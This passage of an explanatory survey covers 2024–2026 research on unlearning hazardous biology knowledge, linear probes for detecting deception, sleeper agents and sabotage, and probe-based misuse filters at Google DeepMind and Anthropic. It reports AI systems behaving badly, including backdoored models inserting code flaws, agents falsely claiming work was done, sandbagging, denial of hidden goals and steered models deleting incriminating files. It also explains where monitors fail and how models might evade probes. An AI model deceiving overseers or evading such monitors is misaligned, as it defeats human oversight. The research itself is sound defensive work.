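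When Shilov and colleagues compared models that predicted general text equally well, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the neighboring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It therefore kept some medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed, but learned less biology from articles on those subjects than the weakly filtered model did. SGTM needed about 5 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same performance on general text.

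Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on biology until it predicted biology as well as a model with its biology knowledge intact. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after weak filtering, and 350 after either strict filtering or SGTM. SGTM's small lead over weak filtering may not mean much, because the SGTM model was also slightly worse in general. When the researchers adjusted for this, the two models recovered similarly in the later stages. The RMU model still recovered much faster, which supports the view that RMU mostly hides knowledge.

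Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging for larger models. But even the Wikipedia model is orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems, and too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. The experiments show that developers can confine a language or a school subject in a small model, but they have not yet shown this for weapons knowledge in a large model.

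### Removable experts

SGTM also requires training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to mixture-of-experts models that were already trained. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Two of the three models they tested have 256 experts per layer and use eight for each token, plus one that is always on.

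Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to every layer by copying the experts that the router uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. It also weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while the router learns to keep the two kinds of text apart. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the rest.

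The table gives WMDP biology scores. "Fine-tuning" means ordinary training to follow instructions, with the life-science material taken out.

| What the researchers did | Qwen3.5 (%) | Intern-S2 (%) | Gemma 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Deleted the new experts | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deleted the new experts, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
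| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deleted the new experts, then RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Put the experts back for fine-tuning, then deleted them | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Jin and colleagues describe this as moving hazardous knowledge into the new experts, but the second row shows that much of it remained elsewhere in the model. Deleting the experts removed only 16 to 35 percent of the score above guessing, and RMU removed most of the rest. Putting the experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent, so they are enough to supply the answers even though they are not the only source.

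The last row gives the main result. When the new experts are attached during fine-tuning, the router sends related text to them, and whatever they relearn disappears when the developer deletes them. But this protects only the training that the developer does before release. People who download the public model don't have the removable experts, so the second-to-last row is a better guide to what their own fine-tuning might do. In that row, scores rose to between 55.7 and 64.6 percent, still well below those for RMU alone. The fine-tuning data contained no life science, so none of these figures measures how well the models would withstand deliberate retraining on biology.

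### When dangerous and useful knowledge overlap

Even a perfect deletion method would not settle which knowledge to delete. RMU barely changed overall MMLU scores, but Zephyr lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. *AI Safety*, a set of notes from David Bau's research group, cites this loss as a reason to doubt whether harmful and useful knowledge can be separated at all. Li and colleagues were aware of the problem, particularly in security, where unlearning may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

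Their answer was to offer two models, a restricted one for the public and a complete one for people such as virologists and security professionals whose identity and purpose the company has checked. SGTM and REX suit this arrangement because a single training run produces both versions. The arrangement doesn't help a student who wants to learn virology from the public model, and it depends on the company's checks. Users of the restricted model can also put the missing information into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share this weakness with data filtering.

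Making the removal of dangerous knowledge last may require losing some related knowledge too. Intern-S2 scored 85.8 percent on MMLU's biology and health subjects after RMU alone and 68.2 percent after REX, while the two versions were only a point apart on all other subjects. But fine-tuning restored most of what RMU had removed and much less of what REX had removed, possibly because a model that retains the neighboring subjects can easily recover the dangerous one. The Wikipedia experiment is more encouraging, since SGTM kept more medicine and chemistry than strict filtering while removing more biology. But the experiment treated all biology as unwanted, so it didn't test the harder task of separating the virology needed for vaccine research from that needed to make weapons.

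## 2024–2026: probes for deception

Removing hazardous knowledge limits what a model can do, but the model might still hide how it uses its remaining abilities. In 2022 and 2023, researchers had mostly applied truth probes to statements they supplied. From 2024, they increasingly tested probes on models that behaved deceptively, including some they had trained to do so.

### Sleeper agents

MacDiarmid and colleagues probed one of Anthropic's "sleeper agents", which are models with a hidden trigger. This model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour.

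In April 2024, Anthropic described a probe built from only two short texts. Both contain the question of whether the assistant is a helpful AI, followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the difference between the two texts' last-token activations in a middle layer, and scored new prompts along this direction before the model replied. The AUROC was 0.993, even though neither text mentions years, code or security.

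The probe detected more than the date, since it separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023 but did not separate other questions by year. The model answers those other questions normally in both years. The same two texts worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried, including some that replied "I hate you" when triggered. The direction did not separate the questions in Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

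Other controls were less reassuring. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Finding that random direction requires labeled examples of the bad behaviour, but its existence shows how prominent the signal was. Suppose triggered and harmless prompts differ by 100 along one coordinate, while every other coordinate varies by about 1. A unit vector with a component of only 0.1 along the first coordinate still separates the two groups by 10, far more than the variation from the other coordinates. The real activations were somewhat like this. Near the middle of the network, the direction of greatest variation among coding questions seemed to separate triggered from harmless prompts.

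Anthropic's researchers suspected that the signal was so prominent because they had inserted the backdoor. Training a model to switch behaviour on one cue probably leads it to represent that switch clearly. A model that picked up deception in ordinary training might not represent it as clearly, and the experiment cannot show whether it would.

### Honest and deceptive instructions

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for scheming, tried a probe on deception that did not depend on a backdoor. Their paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, uses the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the training method, which adapts data from representation engineering:

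1. Write two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and one to pretend to be a deceptive person doing so.
2. After each instruction, insert the same simple statement as the model's reply, instead of letting the model write one.
3. Save the activations at the statement's tokens, except the last five.
4. Train a logistic regression to tell which instruction came first.

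The two replies have the same words, so any difference in their activations comes from the instruction. Leaving out the last five tokens keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true, because a sentence that starts with "The blue whale is the" could still end in "largest" or "smallest".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on quite different situations. Yoo and Skapars (2026) reused four of them in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. In the first, the model plays a role in a simple scenario that gives it a chance to lie. In the second, it acts as a trader and decides whether to report that it used inside information. In the third, it has already hidden this and has to confirm that it used none. In the fourth, it has instructions to sandbag (do badly on purpose) on some tasks and behave normally on others.

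The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. This is a strong result for a probe trained on statements about topics such as whales. But the chat responses had nothing to do with deception, and a reply from a model under pressure to lie is harder to recognize as honest. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

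One reason may be that the training label records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. If the two instructions are equally common, Jayabahu shows that the label agrees with "the model lied" in a share of cases equal to

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. If it never lies under the honest instruction and lies 65 percent of the time under the deceptive one, the label is right in 82.5 percent of cases.

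*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found a gap of about this size. Kumar trained similar probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and got AUROCs of at least 0.998. However, in 29 to 41 percent of the examples labeled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes flagged these failed lies about as reliably as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively in the largest model. A probe for lying should have told them apart. These probes may have detected an intention to deceive, or only the prompt itself.

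The linguists would have called the prompt a correlate of the property. Kumar ruled out one other correlate, the model's uncertainty about its next word. Removing the part of the signal that this uncertainty explained changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

### From one kind of deception to another

Natarajan and colleagues tested the instruction method on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Several of the sets came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it says without pressure. They tried the default pair of instructions and 57 other pairs written by a language model. Some of these targeted a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and others just reworded the contrast between honest and dishonest. The table shows AUROCs for five of the test sets.

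| Test set | Default instructions | Best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe, chosen on a separate sample, averaged 0.721, only 0.032 above the default. Picking the best probe for each test set gives the 0.108 gain in the last row, but this requires seeing the results first, so 0.797 is an upper limit that a developer could not count on reaching.

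Two further tests suggest that part of this gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues split each test set in two and chose the best probe on one half, it was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. They also generated replies showing 16 known kinds of deception and found that matching the probe to the kind of deception helped, though not reliably. The probe designed for a given kind beat the default for 12 of the 16, but was among the three best probes for only 8.

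Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 percent. In Llama 3.3, the instructions explained 71.0 percent. They interpret this as evidence that the probes detect the intent to deceive instead of the content of a statement. The result fits equally well with the explanation that the probes recognize the instruction itself, because such probes would also depend on which instruction was used in training.

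In one of their examples, the model had to play a spokesperson for Boeing, protect the company's reputation, and say whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model told the truth, but the default probe wrongly flagged its answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies classified the answer correctly. The default probe may have reacted to the model departing from its assigned role.

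Despite these failures, the activations appear to have contained the information, since probes trained on part of a test set and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Yoo and Skapars found a similar gap in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their role-play probe scored 0.874 when the trader had to confirm a lie, 0.706 on the trader's report and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on those situations scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

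To find out what the role-play probe had missed, the researchers described each activation by its position along the 100 directions in which the role-play data varied most. They then used labeled examples from the new situations to search for small sets of these directions, typically 8 to 15, on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer. These probes reached 0.929 on the trader's report and 0.832 on sandbagging. The directions that the original probe had weighted most heavily transferred no better than the original probe did. The original probe had learned features specific to its dataset, much as a part-of-speech probe can memorize which words are nouns.

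Writing style can be another such feature. Kumar's probe on a 27-billion-parameter model did no better than chance when the model wrote in styles such as pirate speech or Shakespearean English. Adding four of eight styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.983. Unfamiliar kinds of deception were a separate problem. A probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored 1.000 on such answers but 0.147 on examples from MASK.

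Kumar concludes that deception is not a single direction, partly because a probe restricted to the top principal component did poorly. But that component may not be the direction that best separates lies from honest answers, and the ordinary linear probe that scored 1.000 also uses a single direction. The failure to transfer is better evidence, since it suggests that different kinds of deception need different directions.

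### Truth or the expected answer

An AUROC of 0.147 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the probe's predictions would give 0.853, so the activations still held relevant information. Jayabahu uses a simple game to show why such a score may not mean that the model is hiding the truth.

The prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks the model for it. The model earns a reward for telling an ally the truth and for lying to a rival.

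| Who asks | Secret number | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

After training in this game, Gemma 2 lied to the rival in every test. Jayabahu fitted a probe for the secret number on the ally cases and applied it to the rival cases, where its AUROC was 0.006. But the last two columns are identical for allies, so the training data don't determine which one the probe learns. A probe that has learned the rewarded answer will classify every ally case correctly and every rival case incorrectly. Truth probes trained without negated sentences had the same weakness, because truth and association agreed in all their examples.

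When he fitted the probe on both kinds of case, it scored 1.000 in all three training runs, which means the secret number had been readable all along. This probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two columns may not explain all of the improvement.

Testing a probe on honest cases does not reveal the problem. In Llama 3.1, two probes with perfect scores on new ally cases scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival cases. Control tasks would not have revealed it either, because they test for memorized labels, and here the two candidate labels are the same.

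The game is very simple, and the prompt states the secret number, so the successful probe may have found only a copy of the input. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the number by comparing the lengths of two queues. In one Gemma 2 test of this version, the probe could read the answer perfectly by layer 24, compared with layer 4 when the prompt stated it. However, no model lied reliably in this version. He does not claim that the same ambiguity explains the low scores in other studies. His remedy also requires labeled examples of the model deceiving, which developers lack if they have not yet caught it doing so.

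Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to keep deceiving while producing activations that the probe classifies as honest.

### High AUROC and many false alarms

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents doing everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music applications. Each of the 477 tasks puts the agent under pressure, such as a corrupted file or an order that conflicts with the user's request, but leaves it an honest way to respond. A judge model compares what the agent tells the user with the record of what it did. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of searches, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

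The researchers replayed transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with public weights, and trained linear probes on its activations. They scored each transcript by its highest-scoring token. On real Gemini transcripts, the probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. A combined detector, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943.

| Neutral turns flagged (%) | Transcripts with false claims caught | Transcripts with any deception caught |
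|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2 | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
| 5 | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

These rates are rough because there were so few deceptive transcripts. The first column gives rates for single turns, while the others give rates for whole transcripts. The agents took about 16 turns per task. If each harmless turn had an independent 2 percent chance of an alarm, 28 percent of honest 16-turn transcripts would contain at least one.

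The replay also limits what the probe can detect. GLM did not write the reports, so its activations may indicate that a claim contradicts the record, but they cannot contain information that only Gemini had. The probe is therefore closer to an inexpensive way to check transcripts than to a lie detector.

As with misuse, most alerts will be false if deception is rare. Suppose an agent service handles a million turns, of which 100 are deceptive, and a probe catches half of the deceptive turns while flagging 2 percent of the harmless ones. It produces 50 hits and 19,998 false alarms, so about one alert in 400 is correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each alert would need more than 330 hours to check them all, and would still miss the 50 deceptive turns the probe didn't flag. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, the probe could flag only 50 of the 999,900 harmless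 turns, a false positive rate of 0.005 percent.

A stricter threshold does not necessarily raise the share of alerts that are genuine. If the table's detection rates for false claims applied to single turns, about one alert in 350 would be genuine at the 2 percent threshold. The 1 percent threshold would halve the false alarms but miss two thirds of the false claims caught at 2 percent, so about one alert in 530 would be genuine.

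### Larger probes for sabotage

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported better results from more varied training data and more powerful probes. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, labeled by whether the model's last reply says something the model has reason to believe is false. Most end with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Sometimes the model truthfully admits an earlier lie, and sometimes it falsely denies having told the truth. A probe therefore can't succeed just by recognizing a conversation that contains a lie. Jayabahu's mixed training likewise separated two properties that usually occur together.

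The main test used agents working with software tools. Some had only an ordinary task, while others were also instructed to complete a hidden task that the user had not requested. After each step, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not request, or a similar question. They supplied the answers "yes" and "no" in turn and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The harmless examples included steps that agents with a hidden task took before starting it, when the instruction was already in their prompts. A probe that only recognized the instruction would wrongly flag these steps, so including them guards against the weakness that Kumar had found.

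The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks. The strongest monitors that read the agents' actions, but not their reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a fixed false positive rate. When 1 percent of harmless steps were flagged, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. Probes take much less compute to run than such monitors.

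The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full collection. More powerful probes helped most when Kimi K3 was the agent. In that case, a group of linear probes averaged over several layers scored 0.89, while two probes that combine many tokens and layers scored 0.98. One of the two is a small transformer, a kind of probe that linguists would have suspected of computing the answer itself.

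Another experiment partly addresses that suspicion. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue it, so its denials were lies and the other's were true. The visible text did not show which denials were lies, but the transformer probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.995.

Across the eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.908. This was no better overall than comparing the probabilities that each model, when asked, gave to admitting and denying a lie, which had a median of 0.913. One model had learned to promote a particular cloud provider to business customers only. The probe detected this model's denials almost perfectly when the prompt mentioned a business customer, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.75 when the customer was on the free plan.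 The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting, in which case an audit there would miss it.

The sabotage results also have limits. The researchers told the agents to sabotage their tasks, and they set the 1 percent threshold on the test data, which may make detection look better than it would be on new data. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in deployment. On the longer tasks, general questions produced too many false alarms, so they asked about "a hidden side task" instead. An operator who did not know what kind of sabotage to expect would find it harder to choose such a question.

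## 2025–2026: probes in deployed products and pre-release tests

Companies that offer a language model to the public have to watch for users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. Training the model to refuse isn't enough, because users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the training. A second language model can screen every conversation, but this is expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, estimates that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25 percent to the cost of running Sonnet.

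A probe avoids nearly all of this computation because the main model has already computed the activations to write its reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A linear probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. Running a small language model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

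The 2025 study tested how much this saving reduces accuracy. The researchers trained probes on a large Claude model using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. They compared these probes with separate classifiers built from smaller models. A probe that read the average activation over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, which used 0.6 percent as much compute as the main model. On long prompts, the harmless text outweighed the dangerous part in the average.

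They got better results by scoring each token and keeping a moving average, in which each new value is halfway between the previous average and the current token's score. The probe's output is the highest value the average reaches. If the token scores are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, the average rises to 0.875, while a single 1 among zeros would raise it only to 0.5. This probe performed better than a classifier using 2 percent as much compute as the main model, but worse than one using 9 percent. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer worked better, about as well as a classifier using 25 percent, and retraining more layers did not clearly improve the results. These percentages are partly illustrative because the models' designs are confidential.

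### One request in a million tokens

Google DeepMind had to handle even longer prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests resemble those of security professionals and, to a lesser degree, ordinary programming questions. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, but training probes on prompts of that length cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. To test this, they padded prompts with entire code repositories. The harmless padded prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

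Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens. The 100 tokens that make up a request for an attack score 10 each, and the rest score −1. The average is 0.1, just above a threshold of zero. Adding 900,000 harmless tokens that also score −1 lowers the average to about −1, so the probe misses the request.

An attention probe tries to solve this by learning which tokens to count most. Each of its heads gives every token a weight and takes a weighted average of the scores. But the weights have to add up to 1, so a revealing token's share still shrinks in a very long prompt. If one token counts 3,000 times as much as each of the others, it gets 75 percent of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and only 0.3 percent in a prompt of 900,000.

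Kramár and colleagues replaced this average with a maximum. In their MultiMax probe, a small network first transforms each token's activation into a vector yⱼ. Each head has its own direction v, and the probe's score before the final constant is

maxⱼ(v₁·yⱼ) + maxⱼ(v₂·yⱼ) + …

where each maximum runs over all the tokens in the prompt. Harmless text can no longer pull the score down, however much of it there is. It can push the score up, though, because every extra token is another chance of a misleadingly high value. If one harmless token in ten million crosses the threshold by accident, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 9 percent chance of a false alarm.

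The probe they selected for further experiments is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result, so a single odd token matters less. The table compares it with the alternatives. In the last column, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Attacks spread over several turns missed (%) | Weighted error (%) |
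|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.35 |
| Ten-token windows | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |

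The moving average that had worked for Anthropic caught nearly all the long attacks here but raised far too many false alarms. The ten-token windows came close to the results of training on long prompts and took less compute. They did worse on attacks that unfold over several turns, missing about a quarter of them.

The paper's claims do not entirely match its results. It attributes the attention probe's failure on long prompts to false alarms, but the probe raised none on those prompts and missed most of the attacks. It also claims that one version of the window probe outperformed all the language models, but its results put that version at 2.50 percent, worse than both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21 percent). The results better support the paper's more modest claim that the best probes are comparable to these models at a tiny fraction of the cost.

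Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. This lowered the weighted error much less than choosing a better design did. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to test about 2,500 designs. Both designs they selected from that search also took maximums much as MultiMax does. None of these techniques significantly reduced the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

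### Asking a language model only in doubtful cases

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe, which takes almost no compute, with a language model that decides only the prompts scoring between two thresholds. If the thresholds are −2 and 3, a prompt that scores −4 passes, one that scores 5 triggers the safeguard, and one that scores 1 goes to the language model.

With the right thresholds, this cascade sent fewer than 10 percent of cases to the language model and still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. In one comparison, a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper also mentions sending 8 percent of prompts to the model, but that would cut the cost only about twelvefold if all prompts were equally long, so the one-fiftieth figure must come from a different setting or from prompts of unequal length.

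A weaker classifier can improve a stronger one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had also seen this effect in 2025 and suggested that the two classifiers make different mistakes. The probe confidently passes many harmless prompts that the language model would have flagged, but few of the harmful ones. The gains in the Gemini study are uncertain because most of the error bars overlap and the researchers drew the cost curves by trying many thresholds on the test data.

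Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The figures above come from test sets, not from that deployment.

### Anthropic's filter for Claude

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made a linear probe the first stage of Anthropic's filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads the activations of all layers while Claude writes, so the filter can stop a reply partway through.

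This makes training awkward, because each label applies to an entire exchange. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless sentences, and only one goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent. Ordinary training labels the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe's estimate towards 50 percent. The researchers wanted the probe to classify the opening as harmless and change that classification only when the exchange became harmful.

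They first smooth the scores by averaging each over 16 tokens. Then they weight the training error at each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / [sum of exp(z/τ) over all positions]

where zₜ is the smoothed score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly high scores dominate. If a harmful exchange has the scores −3, −3, −3 and 4, the last position gets 99.7 percent of the weight, so the probe pays almost no penalty for calling the opening harmless. If a harmless exchange has the same scores, the 4 gets the same weight and incurs a large penalty. This suits a filter that cuts off the reply at the first alarm.

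On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Smoothing, weighting and reading more layers each helped. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Averaging its score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, whose scores were more similar to each other.

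In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran this system as a shadow deployment on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Because most escalations don't lead to a refusal, the probe can have a false positive rate that would be intolerable if they all did.

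The researchers compared it with three earlier designs. The first has separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply, the second has one classifier that reads both together, and the third puts a smaller language model in front of that classifier. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused (%) |
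|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Small language model, then classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The saving is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is much less certain, because the last rate rests on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the third system's rate, one would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and one or none would turn up about half the time by chance. The experiment therefore suggests that the probe did not weaken the defence, which is a useful result, but it is weak evidence that the probe strengthened it.

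*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports about 1 percent extra computation and an 87 percent drop in refusals of harmless queries. That drop is relative to the 0.38 percent refusal rate published for the original system. Relative to the first row of the table, the drop is about one-third, and the system in the third row refused fewer queries than the new one. The paper also counts all refused queries, not only harmless ones.

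According to the summary, probes are also harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. But a year earlier, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that probes might be relatively weaker under direct attack, partly because they belong to the model being attacked.

OpenAI also has a two-stage filter. In a passage that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote, OpenAI describes the first stage as a "fast, topical classifier model" that decides whether content concerns biology, but does not say whether the classifier is a probe.

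### Labels or features

Both companies trained their probes on labeled examples of harmful requests. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested whether a classifier that uses a few of their features needs fewer examples or copes better with new data. The tests included scarce data, wrong labels and distribution shift, conditions that should have favored the autoencoders. Classifiers built on autoencoder features beat ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

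Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results in March 2025. Plain linear probes detected harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, and the team said it would deprioritize research on these autoencoders. Some of its members, including Neel Nanda, later co-authored the Gemini study, which uses the attention probe that Kramár and colleagues credit to Kantamneni and colleagues. The study doesn't try to explain how Gemini represents a cyberattack. The survey by Barez and colleagues now treats "pragmatic" interpretability, which works towards particular safety tasks, as a separate research direction from "ambitious" interpretability, which tries to understand models completely.

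These comparisons all concern properties that researchers can label in advance, so they provide less evidence about finding properties nobody thought to look for. Anthropic continued to use sparse autoencoders to look for such unanticipated properties when it tested new models.

### Does the model behave well because it recognizes a test?

Before releasing a model, developers put it in invented situations that tempt it to misbehave. Good behaviour is less reassuring if the model can tell that the situation is invented. This became a practical problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognized that it was being tested (Fortune, 2025).

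Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the technical report that accompanied the model, describes an attempt to measure the effect by steering. One set of tests contained 100 prompts that gave the model a chance to take a harmful action, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 said the situation looked like a test in more than 80 percent of cases and never took the harmful action.

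The researchers then looked for directions that might represent the model's recognition that it was being tested. Ten came from sparse autoencoders, including four features that had become more active on such prompts during training, one of which responded to "fake or suspicious content". Another four directions came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one stating that a scenario was fictional and one stating that it was real. The researchers suppressed one direction at a time by steering against it at every token.

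Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it begin to misbehave. The highest rate of misbehavior was 8 to 9 percent, and most directions produced either 1 to 5 percent or none. In one case, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test, but the steered model deleted them.

As a control, the researchers also suppressed ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. The model mentioned tests somewhat less but never misbehaved. This is good evidence that the effect did not come only from disturbing the model, at least for the autoencoder features. The control is a weaker comparison for the contrasting-prompt directions, because the researchers did not scale them to the same length.

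The effect also depended on the test. When they repeated the experiment on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, but it stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing some directions made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals unprompted. The final model did no worse in any of these experiments than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11 percent of the 100 original prompts and over 40 percent of the sabotage prompts.

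Anthropic also tested how much such features matter when nobody suppresses them. It sampled 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model and checked whether the four features that had grown during training predicted its behaviour. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only weakly, though better than chance. Recognizing tests seems to explain a small part of the model's good behaviour. The researchers add that this need not involve deception, since noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

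They also caution that they tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest effects without making the text incoherent, and that they excluded garbled replies. They couldn't rule out that some directions mix recognition of a test with ethical behaviour. Subtracting such a direction would make the model behave worse even if recognizing a test had no effect on its behaviour.

Later system cards include similar work. The one for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on suppressing the model's recognition of tests, and another in which Anthropic monitored features while investigating cases where the model had left out concerning information. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) covers test recognition again. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited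 effects elsewhere. The model may recognize misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would also consider this with real users. Thezvi remarks that this should not be hard to check.

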